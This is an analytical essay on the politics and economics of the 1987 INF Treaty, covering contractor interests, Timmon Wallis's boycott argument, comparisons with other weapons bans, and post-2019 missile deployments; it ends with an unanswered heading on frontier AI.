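The five senators who voted against the treaty were Helms, Wallop, Hollings, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire and Steve Symms of Idaho, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Hollings was a conservative Democrat and the others were conservative Republicans. None came from a state with a plant on the treaty's list, so ideology describes the opponents much better than geography. Two other senators did not vote, one of whom was probably Biden, who was recovering from brain surgery. At least eight of the ten senators from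 states with a listed plant, and probably nine, therefore voted in favour.

With so few votes against, though, the test is weak. If the five no votes had been spread at random among the 100 senators, there would have been about a 58% chance that none came from the plant states. Even if senators from those states had been three times as likely as the others to vote no, that chance would still have been about 23%. The result rules out widespread opposition among missile-state senators, but a modest local influence could easily have gone undetected.

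The roll call also doesn't show what senators said in private, or which of them might have resisted earlier if the treaty had threatened a busy production line. Congress had already paid for the missiles, so even a senator who cared only about local contracts had little reason to vote no.

Political scientists have also asked whether contracts sway votes to buy weapons, when the money has yet to be awarded. James Lindsay's 1990 article in the American Journal of Political Science used statistical models of congressional votes on strategic weapons. It found that members' general political outlook predicted their votes far better than the contracts a weapon brought to their constituents, which had little effect. Lindsay's *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, published a year later, used the Pershing II as one of four case studies and found that Congress's influence on nuclear weapons policy had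 grown since the 1960s. Legislators therefore had the power to protect such a missile, but local contracts seldom led them to use it.

*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues*, a later journal article, agrees that most research ranks ideology first but argues that researchers define economic interest too narrowly. They usually count only what constituents earn by supplying the military and leave out the constituents' economic stake in the wider aims of security policy. By that standard, a list of missile plants is a poor measure of what a state stood to gain or lose from the treaty.

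The vote on Hollings's amendment would be a better test of local interest than the final roll call. Senators could vote for the amendment to protect future GLCM work and still support a popular treaty two days later, and 28 voted for the amendment. A yes vote from Wilson would prove little, because many Republicans who favoured high defence spending had military reasons to agree with Hollings. Yes votes from Cranston, Chiles and Graham, the three Democrats from the states that built the missile, would be much better evidence. The index to the Congressional Record's *Votes in Senate* lists the roll call on the amendment at page 12371.

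## Did boycotts of nuclear contractors help bring about the treaty?

In the 1980s, shoppers and city councils put pressure on some American companies over nuclear weapons. Timmon Wallis, who runs the disarmament group NuclearBan.US, argues in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* that this pressure helped produce the INF Treaty. There is very little evidence that the campaigns influenced the treaty, and most of their successes came after Reagan had signed it.

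Wallis tries to explain why Reagan signed a disarmament treaty in 1987, after the American peace movement had shrunk. The movement was at its largest between 1981 and 1984. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a "nuclear freeze", a halt to the arms race. Reagan's policy did not change, and the movement shrank after his re-election in November 1984. Wallis therefore looks for a pressure that was still growing in 1986 and 1987, and finds it in boycotts of weapons makers and in local laws that denied them public money.

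By then, he argues, the campaigns threatened the profits of some of the country's largest corporations, which had helped pay for Reagan's re-election and asked his administration for relief. The campaigners wanted to end the whole arms race, which would have endangered Reagan's $1.5 trillion military build-up. The missiles in Europe were a tiny part of that build-up and were already paid for, so Reagan gave them up to calm the movement and protect the rest. Wallis thinks a boycott could succeed where marches had failed because companies have brands to protect and respond to public opinion more readily than politicians do.

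### Nuclear-free zones

A nuclear-free zone was a town, city or county that had declared itself against nuclear weapons. Most declarations were symbolic, but some had legal force. In December 1983 Takoma Park, Maryland, a city of 18,000 next to Washington, banned investing city money in companies that produced nuclear weapons and required city contractors to certify that they did no such work. Supporters told UPI (1983) that no other American city had restricted its finances in this way.

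By mid-1988 there were 151 nuclear-free zones with 16 million residents, according to the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone* reported about 164 the following year, but only about 15 of them barred city business with firms linked to nuclear weapons.

Chicago became the largest nuclear-free zone with a binding law in March 1986, when it gave private firms two years to end any nuclear weapons work in the city. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, a 1990 law review article, calls Chicago's law "wholly symbolic". A survey of more than 300 Chicago firms with federal contracts had found none that did nuclear weapons work.

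Places with stricter laws often failed to apply them. In 1986, Berkeley, California, banned contracts with nuclear weapons companies unless the city had no reasonable alternative. City staff found that almost every large electronics firm and carmaker did some nuclear business, and in the spring of 1988 the council waived the law to buy six police radios and parts from General Electric and Motorola, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988).

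Marin County, north of San Francisco, passed a similar law in 1986 with 64% of the vote. Officials went on buying GE, Westinghouse, IBM and Ford products through independent dealers. The county closed that loophole only in December 1987, the month Reagan signed the treaty, and reopened it in August 1988 after one county supervisor complained that he could not lease a Ford. Four of the five members of the commission that oversaw the law resigned in protest. The Center for Innovative Diplomacy reported that county departments had asked for 59 exemptions and received 50.

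The campaigners' most ambitious plan was an Oregon proposal to use tax credits to move companies across the state out of nuclear weapons work. Voters rejected it by 59% to 41% in November 1986. Wallis sees the vote as a warning of laws to come, but an 18-point defeat could just as easily have reassured executives.

The law that drew the strongest federal reaction came too late to influence the treaty. In November 1988, Oakland, California, voted to ban nuclear weapons work in the city and to stop buying from or investing in nuclear weapons makers. The Justice Department sued in September 1989, the first federal challenge to a local nuclear-free law, and a judge blocked nearly all of the Oakland law in August 1990.

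### The boycotts of General Electric, Morton Thiokol and AT&T

The best-documented boycott was against GE, which made light bulbs and refrigerators as well as parts for nuclear weapons. The campaign group INFACT, which had led a six-year boycott of Nestlé over the marketing of infant formula in poor countries, launched the GE boycott in June 1986. Its $100,000 media campaign included a television commercial that showed a GE refrigerator full of milk cartons labelled as radioactive. The Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production* reported GE's reply that it took defence work because supporting the government was "the right thing to do". GE had won more than $6 billion in defence contracts the year before.

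Estimates of GE's lost sales come from the campaigners or people sympathetic to them, and they vary. The editor of *National Boycott News*, writing for the media watchdog FAIR about events in 1990, mentioned a reported loss of $60 million, largely from hospitals that refused to buy the company's medical equipment. In Don't Bank on the Bomb's interview *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, INFACT's later director, Kelle Louaillier, put the loss at over $50 million. The highest figure, well over $100 million, appears in *Corporate accountability & the military-industrial complex* (2024), which the arms-industry researcher William Hartung wrote with staff of INFACT's successor organisation. That figure is based on hospitals' commitments to stop buying from GE, some of which might not have led to lost sales.

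Even if GE had lost $100 million in a single year, that would have been less than 2% of its 1985 defence contracts. The boycott was only 18 months old when Reagan signed the treaty, so much of the loss probably came later.

The campaigners also point to GE's advertising, but their figures conflict. Hartung cites INFACT reports from 1989 that GE's spending on image advertising rose 300% between 1984 and 1987. Louaillier said that in 1989 GE spent four times as much on brand advertising as in the previous four years combined. A 300% rise is a fourfold increase, so both figures may come from the same finding, misreported in one case. The boycott began only in mid-1986, and GE took over the television network NBC that year, so GE had other reasons to promote its name.

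GE announced in November 1992 that it would give up the division that made its nuclear weapons components, calling the move a business decision. The campaigners got what they had demanded, though perhaps by coincidence, but this came five years after the treaty, when the Cold War was over and weapons orders were falling.

Wallis is the main source on the other two boycotts, because no independent account of them has been found. In March 1986 the nuclear-free zone movement called a boycott of Morton Thiokol, which made both table salt and rocket motors. The organisers hoped the boycott would remind people of Gandhi's salt march against British rule. A year later the company said the boycott had not affected its business and that it was "proud to be part of the defense industry".

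Wallis adds that a decade later Morton Thiokol was no longer in that industry, but that is true only of the half that kept the salt business. The company split in two in 1989, and the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Will Spin Off Its Aerospace Division* linked the split to the *Challenger* disaster, which investigators had traced to Thiokol's rocket boosters. The other half, Thiokol, remained a defence supplier and became the world's largest producer of solid rocket motors, according to the company history *Thiokol Corporation*.

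AT&T, the telephone company, seems to have been more worried. Its subsidiary ran Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory in New Mexico (Sandia Lab News, 1988). The boycott came when AT&T was competing hard for long-distance customers. Wallis writes that the company's chairman personally led a public relations campaign and said that AT&T played "but a small part" in the nuclear industry. This is Wallis's best example of a company that felt threatened, although he gives no figures for lost customers.

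### Did the companies ask for a treaty?

Wallis says that companies under pressure "naturally turned to the Reagan administration", but he names no company that did so and cites no letter or meeting. He also concedes that there is "no direct evidence" of how the local divestment policies affected the nuclear industry.

He cites lawsuits as a sign that companies disliked the attention. The only company suit he describes is Ford's against Marin County, filed in March 1988, three months after the treaty was signed. Ford said it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but dropped the case after evidence of its Pentagon contracts came out at a public hearing. IBM and Hewlett-Packard threatened to sue.

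Wallis also says that Massachusetts and New York tried to block their cities' laws. The law review article discusses a 1985 case from each state, neither about a boycott. In New York, the courts stopped a proposal to keep military nuclear facilities out of New York City. In Massachusetts, a research company, Arthur D. Little, challenged Cambridge's ban on testing chemical warfare agents and lost.

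A company that wanted relief from these local laws could have asked the Justice Department to challenge them in court, which would have been much simpler than a treaty. Borchers and Dauer (1988), in *Taming the New Breed of Nuclear Free Zone Ordinances*, argued that cities could not legally enforce bans on contracts with weapons makers, partly because other laws required them to accept the lowest responsible bidder. The department could have tested such arguments in 1986 or 1987, but it waited until Oakland's law threatened the government's own operations. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989) reported the department's complaint that the law could force some federal installations to leave.

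Investors did not welcome the prospect of a treaty. In the spring of 1987 shares in defence companies fell by as much as 15% in two weeks, according to Nuclear Times (1987), a peace movement magazine citing the trade paper *Defense News*. *Defense News* blamed hopes of an arms agreement, along with disappointing profits and limits on the defence budget. A minority of investors thought an agreement would increase spending on conventional weapons.

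The White House was in touch with the peace movement that spring, but not for the reason Wallis suggests. On 19 May representatives of five peace groups met officials from the White House and the government's arms control agency. Mark Harrison, a lobbyist for SANE/Freeze, told Nuclear Times that when his side said the administration would need peace groups to get an INF treaty through the Senate, the officials "suddenly perked right up". They apparently thought the movement could help with the vote. Nobody quoted in the article mentioned boycotts.

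None of the companies Wallis names was a prime contractor for the Pershing II or the GLCM. This may help his argument rather than weaken it, because GE could have supported a treaty that scrapped other companies' missiles. According to Louaillier, GE made the neutron triggers for American nuclear warheads, and the treaty left the warheads alone. But Wallis treats the contractors as one industry, when the companies under pressure were not the ones that lost missiles. Martin Marietta and General Dynamics, which did lose them, sold almost nothing in shops, so they had no reason to give up a missile to placate shoppers.

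### Had the government already paid for the missiles?

Wallis writes that by the end of 1987 all the money for the GLCM had gone and all the missiles "had been built and sent to Europe". That is wrong, since 102 of them were still at the factories that November and the Dutch base had none. His cost figure, "more than $1 billion", is also far below the GAO's.

The mistakes hardly weaken his argument, though, because Congress had already funded the last GLCMs. The argument is even stronger for the Pershing II, which Wallis barely discusses and whose last order came two years earlier.

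### Did Reagan give up the missiles to calm the movement?

Reagan proposed scrapping these missiles in November 1981, two years before Takoma Park's law and more than four years before the boycotts. Wallis could reply that nobody expected Moscow to accept in 1981, and that the question is why Reagan stood by the offer when Moscow finally accepted it. But the lopsided Soviet concessions and the damage from the Iran-Contra affair gave Reagan strong reasons to do so without any boycott. Wallis himself gives Gorbachev much of the credit and argues only that the Soviet concessions are not a sufficient explanation.

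Wallis also credits the boycotts partly on the grounds that the rest of the movement had nearly disappeared. According to The Nation, however, many organisers moved from the streets into electoral and legislative campaigns, and their pressure on members of Congress made the White House more flexible in negotiations. This lobbying attracted less attention than a march of a million people, but it continued after 1984 and was a more direct route to a treaty than a boycott of light bulbs.

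The treaty did not end the campaigns against weapons makers, even if Reagan hoped it would. INFACT kept up its boycott of GE until 1993, and Oakland passed its law the year after the signing. The spread of nuclear-free zones slowed, from 27 new ones in 1986 to about 13 between mid-1988 and the autumn of 1989. That fits Wallis's view that the treaty weakened the movement, but the Cold War was also ending by 1989.

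### What is left of the argument

One part of Wallis's case worth keeping is his idea that governments give up the weapons they can most easily do without. The 572 missiles NATO planned for Europe were a small part of the 16,600 new warheads that he says the United States was adding to its arsenal, and Reagan consistently refused to trade away SDI, which was still growing.

Yet when Reagan first offered to give up the missiles, Congress had paid for only 11 GLCMs and no Pershing IIs. If the Soviet Union had accepted then, the contractors would have lost almost all of their orders. George H. W. Bush later cancelled the Midgetman and the rail-based Peacekeeper when most of their cost was still to come. The low remaining cost of the INF missiles therefore explains why nobody fought for them in 1987 better than it explains why Reagan chose to give them up.

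Wallis's other general claim is that companies would rather accept a small treaty than face a growing campaign against them. This is plausible, but a company would have to believe the treaty would end the campaign. INFACT wanted GE to stop making nuclear weapons, so scrapping two missiles that other companies had built would not have satisfied it. The companies are known to have advertised, played down their nuclear work, threatened lawsuits and, in GE's case, eventually left the business.

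GE's letters to the White House in 1986 and 1987 would be the best place to look for the kind of request Wallis imagines. Reagan had been a GE spokesman before he went into politics, so the company would have had little trouble getting him to listen.

The boycotts may have had a smaller effect, discouraging companies with household names from criticising the treaty. If GE had spoken against a popular disarmament agreement, it would have given INFACT free publicity. This could not explain why Martin Marietta and General Dynamics kept quiet, since they had hardly any customers who could boycott them.

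## Which conditions let a treaty abolish a whole class of weapons?

Boycotts did little to bring about the INF Treaty. The events of 1987 and 1988 suggest eight other explanations for its easy passage, and each is a possible condition for abolishing a class of weapons.

| Condition | What has to be true | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Production nearly finished | The last funded order is in the past and the factories have delivered most of the weapons | Economic |
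| Small revenue share | The weapon brings each main manufacturer no more than a few per cent of its yearly sales | Economic |
| Follow-on work | Other contracts can keep the plants and staff busy | Economic |
| Narrow class | The ban leaves closely related products legal, so the technology survives | Economic |
| One buyer that has decided to stop | A single government is the only important customer, and it has chosen to give the weapon up | Both |
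| Strong political backing | The country's leader wants the treaty and the legislature has the votes to approve it | Political |
| Matching sacrifice | The main rival gives up at least as much | Political |
| Verifiable ban | Each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond | Political |

The INF Treaty met all eight conditions, though most of Martin Marietta's other work was in a different state from its Pershing staff. The list of conditions comes from the INF case, so this match proves little, and bans on other weapons are a better test.

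### Biological weapons, 1972

Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The Army had made the weapons at its own arsenal in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and done the research at Fort Detrick, Maryland, so no prime contractor stood to lose a production line. The government turned part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre and gave laboratories at Pine Bluff to the Food and Drug Administration. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974.

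The Biological Weapons Convention had no enforcement mechanism, as the website The Reagan Vision points out. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Countries can therefore agree to a ban without verification, but this one did not abolish the weapons.

American drug companies did not oppose the Biological Weapons Convention's ban itself. They took an interest only in the 1990s, when governments tried to add inspections. Their trade association worried that inspectors would learn trade secrets, and the George W. Bush administration cited the risk to confidential business information as one of its reasons for rejecting the draft inspection protocol in 2001.

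### Chemical weapons, 1993

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. American companies had almost no weapons sales to lose. The Army had stopped producing nerve-gas shells in 1990, after the chemical companies Occidental and Mobay refused to sell it an ingredient. But many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons, so the treaty needed inspectors in commercial plants. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a fact sheet posted by the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies.

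The industry supported it anyway. According to the fact sheet, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had more than 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, had backed a treaty for over a decade. Associations of smaller chemical firms, drug companies and biotechnology companies also wanted the Senate to approve it. In March 1997 the chemical association's president said that senators acted surprised whenever he came to promote the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

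Chemical companies helped shape the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their experts advised the negotiators in Geneva, the companies opened plants for trial visits, and the final rules let a site shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, and the industry warned that American exporters could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year if the Senate rejected it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty a burden on business and suggested that the industry also backed it in the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

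The drug companies' trade association supported this treaty and later resisted inspections for biological weapons, so it evidently had no fixed attitude to arms control. It expected the biological inspections to do companies more harm. The microbe in a drug company's tank may be a valuable secret, and a biological weapons inspector would want to sample it.

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, seven more than it needed. If the industry had joined the opponents, it could plausibly have changed the eight votes needed to block approval. Of the six cases, this is the only one where the position of business may have decided the result.

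### Anti-personnel mines, 1997

More than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States did not, although its mine makers had very little to lose.

The best evidence on the companies is Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997), which linked 47 American firms to antipersonnel mines. Most supplied parts, such as diodes and resistors, that also go into household goods. No company made a mine from start to finish, and mines did not appear to be a significant source of income for any of them. The largest recipient, Alliant Techsystems, won $336 million in mine contracts between 1985 and 1995, or about $31 million a year, including contracts for anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover. Production had apparently stopped in November 1996, and the Pentagon planned no purchases before fiscal 2005. It had also asked Alliant to redesign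 one system to carry only anti-tank mines.

Human Rights Watch asked all 47 companies to renounce any future role in making anti-personnel mines. Seventeen agreed, beginning with Motorola, seventeen refused, and thirteen did not answer in writing. Several of these companies also figure in the history of the INF Treaty. Hughes Aircraft agreed, while General Electric, Thiokol and Lockheed Martin, which had absorbed Martin Marietta, refused. Lockheed Martin said it had never produced mines, and Human Rights Watch replied that the company was listed in Pentagon records as having worked on four mine systems.

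The survey measured whether companies would make a public promise, not whether they supported the treaty. The companies knew that a campaign would target those that refused, so some may have agreed only to avoid the publicity. Refusal did not always mean opposition either. Raytheon said it did not as a rule renounce lines of business, although it had already sold the one in question. Quantic Industries called the issue a political decision and wished the campaigners success. Alliant and CAPCO, a Colorado supplier, did argue that mines that destroy themselves after a set time served the national interest. General Electric wrote that it knew of no active contracts, a reply that Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, called "carefully crafted".

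None of the companies' letters explains why the United States stayed out of the mine ban. The Pentagon had stopped buying mines but had not decided to give them up. It held 14 million, ten million of them self-destructing, and wanted to reserve a million of the older type for Korea. Fifteen retired officers, including John Galvin, the NATO commander who had endorsed the INF Treaty, told President Clinton that the mines were not essential. The serving military disagreed, and Clinton sided with it.

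### Cluster munitions, 2008

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives over an area. The 2008 convention banning them has more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Small details in the convention's definition can matter a great deal to a manufacturer. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. German and Franco-Swedish artillery shells that release two guided submunitions qualified. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb made by the American company Textron, did not qualify because it released 40 small warheads. Textron argued that its weapon left almost no unexploded warheads behind.

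The Pentagon had placed its last order for the bomb in 2007, so Textron relied on foreign buyers such as Saudi Arabia and India. In the spring of 2016, after the Saudi-led coalition had used cluster munitions in Yemen, the Obama administration held up further deliveries to Saudi Arabia. That August, Textron told investors it would end production, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting Washington's approval for foreign sales in that political climate.

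Campaigners had protested against Textron for years, and the convention had made the weapon disreputable in much of the world. The convention may therefore have hurt the product even though it bound neither Textron nor the US government. But the lack of American orders looks like the larger cause. Textron could afford to stop making the bomb because it also owned Bell helicopters and Cessna, which it had bought from General Dynamics.

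### The failure of START II, 1993

START II, which George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have abolished land-based long-range missiles with more than one warhead. The Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and then only on condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences stayed in force. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

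Economic conditions favored the ban on both sides. Congress had stopped buying the Peacekeeper, the American missile most affected. The factory that built Russia's heaviest multi-warhead missiles was in Ukraine, by then a foreign country. Votkinsk, the plant Americans monitored under the INF Treaty, made the single-warhead missiles that Russia would have needed more of, so the ban might have brought it work.

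However, Russia would have given up more than the United States. Land-based missiles with several warheads were the core of Russia's nuclear force, whereas the United States could keep its multiple-warhead missiles on submarines. To stay level, Russia would have had to buy hundreds of new single-warhead missiles when its government could hardly pay its soldiers. The United States retired its Peacekeepers by 2005 without the treaty, and Russia later deployed a new land-based missile with several warheads.

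### What the cases have in common

The table judges each condition mainly for the United States and its companies.

| Condition | INF, 1987 | Biological, 1972 | Chemical, 1993 | Mines, 1997 | Cluster, 2008 | START II, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production nearly finished | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: exports until 2016 | Yes |
| Small revenue share | Yes | Yes: government plants | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
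| Follow-on work | Yes | Yes: research | Yes: civilian trade | Partly: anti-tank mines | Probably | Partly |
| Narrow class | Yes | Civilian uses stay legal | Civilian uses stay legal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One buyer that has decided to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it kept its stockpile | No | US yes, Russia no |
| Strong political backing | Yes, 93–5 | Yes | Enough, 74–26 | Not in the US | Not in the US | US yes, Russia no |
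| Matching sacrifice | Yes | Promised, but Moscow cheated | Yes | No | No | Uneven |
| Verifiable ban | Yes | No | Yes | Weakly | Weakly | Yes |
| Result | In force 1988–2019 | In force since 1975 | In force since 1997 | In force since 1999, without the US | In force since 2010, without the US | Never took effect |

The economic conditions held, at least roughly, in all six cases, including the treaty that failed and the two that the United States refused to join, so they are not enough on their own. It is impossible to tell whether they are necessary, because no case in the table would have cost manufacturers a great deal.

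The bans that bound the United States differed from the rest in two ways. The government had decided to give up the weapons, and the ban had strong political backing. The first condition is somewhat circular, since any government that joins a ban has decided to give up the weapons, but the decision often came years before the treaty. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty to sign, and Reagan proposed scrapping the INF missiles six years before Moscow agreed.

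The list may be missing a simpler condition behind those decisions, which is that the armed forces must think they can manage without the weapon. The INF missiles were 3 to 4% of existing nuclear arsenals, according to Gassert and colleagues, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed giving them up. By contrast, American commanders wanted to keep mines and cluster munitions, and Russia depended on its multi-warhead missiles. This condition fits all six cases better than any condition about the manufacturers.

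Verification and matching concessions from rivals seem to help a treaty abolish a class of weapons, but neither looks necessary. Over 100 countries gave up mines although Russia and China kept theirs, and the ban on biological weapons was agreed without inspections. Matching concessions seem to matter more when the weapon is aimed at one particular rival, as the INF missiles were. Verification makes cheating harder, so it seems to matter more after the signing than before it.

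Six cases cannot settle which conditions matter. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the table covers at most six. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a government that has decided to stop usually stops placing orders too. The worst problem is that the list may leave out bans that weapons makers blocked. If they can kill a ban, they probably do it long before anyone drafts a treaty, so there is no Senate vote to count. A better study would start from proposals, including those that never reached negotiations, and record how busy the factories were when each one was made.

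### Could the contractors have stopped the INF Treaty?

The contractors almost certainly could not have stopped the Senate from approving the treaty. Even if all ten senators from the five states with missile plants had voted against it, the opposition would have had only 15 of the 34 votes it needed. Those ten senators also could not have saved Hollings's amendment on conventional ground-launched cruise missiles, which lost by 41 votes.

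Contractors would have had a better chance earlier and in private, while the administration was still deciding what to ask for. Martin Marietta might have pressed the Army to hold out for the right to convert Pershing IIs into the shorter-range Pershing IB, and General Dynamics might have pressed the Air Force on conventional GLCMs. This sort of lobbying, which Hickman described, might have produced a narrower treaty, but Moscow opposed an exemption for conventional missiles and Reagan wanted a deal.

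American weapons makers had worked against arms control before. In 1927 a lobbyist named William Shearer, paid by three shipbuilding companies, attended the naval talks in Geneva and worked to prevent an agreement. The talks failed, and the arrangement became public in 1929, when he sued the companies for fees he said they still owed him. Britain and the United States were so far apart on cruisers that the talks would probably have failed even without him. The shipbuilders had a motive that the missile makers lacked, because the shipyards were short of work and Congress was considering a large new cruiser programme.

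In 1987 the missile makers could even hope that the treaty would bring them orders. *The INF Treaty, Extended Deterrence, and Assurance* (Costlow 2024) quotes Senator John Warner's observation that most witnesses at the hearings wanted NATO to modernise its remaining forces to make up for the missiles it was losing. Carlucci asked for a nuclear missile that aircraft could fire from a distance and a successor to the Lance, a short-range Army missile. The Bush administration had cancelled both by the end of September 1991. A company that kept quiet in the hope of this work would have been disappointed, but in 1987 it could hardly have foreseen the cancellations.

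The contractors might have resisted such a treaty in 1984, when Congress provided nearly $1 billion for the two missiles in a single year and most of the GLCMs were still to come. Even then, they seem more likely to have pressed privately for a delay than to have campaigned publicly against their main customer.

### How the ban ended

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. According to Costlow, American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s. The end of inspections may have encouraged Russia, but it may just as well have wanted the missile because China was building so many.

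The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing its 9M729 missile beyond the permitted range, and in 2017 of deploying it. Russia denied this, asked for proof and accused the United States in turn over its missile defences in Europe (White, 2019, *Why U.S. May End Reagan Pact on Nuclear Missiles Aimed at Europe*). Russia complained that the launchers for those defences could also fire Tomahawks.

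The treaty covered a narrow class of weapons, which made cheating easier. Each side could test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together the tests produced a banned weapon, even though each might look legal on its own.

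Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. It gave formal notice the following February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. John Bolton, the national security adviser, also objected that the treaty did not restrict China, which had never joined. Costlow cites a Pentagon count of more than 1,500 Chinese intermediate-range missiles.

Two anti-nuclear groups, PAX and ICAN, counted over $1.1 billion of new missile contracts in the three months after Trump announced that the US would leave the treaty, according to Shephard Media's *Missile contracts surge as US exits arms treaty* (2019). Raytheon received $537 million, Lockheed Martin $268 million and Boeing $245 million. ICAN's director wanted Congress to investigate the companies' lobbying.

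The figures are weak evidence that industry wanted the treaty to end. PAX and ICAN acknowledged that they could not tell whether all the contracts were for nuclear weapons, and they counted missiles of any range. The Pentagon signs missile contracts every month, so the total means little without a comparison to the same three months a year earlier. Raytheon's share was about 2% of its 2018 sales. The dispute over the 9M729 had also been public for four years by then, which is enough to explain the withdrawal without any lobbying.

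### The return of the ground-launched Tomahawk

On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher. It could do so this quickly because the Navy's version had stayed legal and in production while the treaty was in force. The Army then ordered Typhon, a mobile system that fires Tomahawks and the Navy's SM-6 missile. Lockheed Martin makes the launcher, and Raytheon, which took over Hughes's missile business, makes the Tomahawk.

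Typhon can hit targets about 1,000 miles away, according to Slayton (2026), in *The Army's main long-range missile battery in Europe fires new weapon*. Each launcher holds four missiles, as the GLCM's did, but American officials say the new missiles will be conventional. Washington has therefore brought back the conventional version, which Hollings and 27 other senators tried to exempt from the treaty in 1988, while the nuclear GLCM remains retired.

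The deployments have been mostly in Asia. The first battery went to the Philippines in 2024 and was still there in September 2026 (DeCamp 2026, *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*). In February 2026 Washington agreed to send more launchers (Gomez 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm*). In May soldiers fired a Tomahawk during an exercise there (Chavez 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*).

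Typhon went to Japan for exercises in 2025, over China's objections, and again in 2026, when it was due to stay. The Japanese defence ministry's local office announced that the US Army would store the system at Kadena Air Base in Okinawa from mid-October, and gave no end date. Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026) reports that the town's mayor demanded that the government withdraw the plan, saying it could become a permanent deployment.

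The missiles have not arrived in Europe. Joe Biden agreed in July 2024 to station Typhon in Germany until Europeans had built their own weapons, but the Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026. Germany's defence minister said this opened a gap in the country's defences (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*). The battalion meant for Europe fired its first Tomahawk in California in September.

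Germany has decided to buy its own Tomahawk missiles from the United States under a deal Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in July (ABC News, *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says*, 2026). In September the two governments agreed that German factories could make American munitions when American firms have too many orders (Sprenger, *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles*, 2026). The first German Tomahawk may not come until 2031, two years later than planned (Großwald, *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production*, 2026).

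Russia has gone further by using such missiles in war. In November 2024 it fired the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile of the banned range, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Ukrainian intelligence now reports a longer-range version of the Iskander, a missile Russia had said stayed within the old 500-kilometre limit (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles*).

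### Is a ban that costs industry little easy to undo?

The two American missiles banned by the INF Treaty suggest that leaving a similar weapon legal reduces the manufacturer's losses but makes the ban easier to reverse. The GLCM had a near-identical sea-launched version that the treaty allowed, so General Dynamics lost little business in 1987, and a replacement was possible within weeks in 2019. The Pershing II had no such counterpart. The Army has been developing Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile with a longer range, but had to start from a new design.

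A country can have the technology for a missile and still be far from fielding a large force. By November 1987, four years after the first GLCMs reached Europe, the Air Force had 309 there. By October 2026, seven years after the treaty ended, the Army had three Typhon batteries, which could together fire 48 missiles before reloading. InternetUA's *Три батареї Typhon за 4 роки провели лише 5 пусків* (2026), a Ukrainian article, reports that the batteries had made about five launches in four years and puts Tomahawk production at roughly 50 a year, about a tenth of what the Navy ordered in fiscal 1989.

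A ban's low cost to industry also gives no one a reason to undo it. If anything, manufacturers who lose a valuable product have more reason to campaign for its return. The chemical weapons treaty cost American companies few sales, and they have shown no interest in reversing it, perhaps because they have adapted to the inspections and would lose trade if the United States left.

Governments have abandoned weapons bans because they felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. Their arms makers do not seem to have asked for this. A ban that cost little to adopt probably falls faster once a government wants to end it, but governments want to end bans for other reasons.

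Restoring the INF ban would be harder now than making it was in 1987. The missiles are already in production, Germany is buying them alongside the Pentagon, and China would also have to give up its own.

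## Does frontier AI meet any of these conditions?

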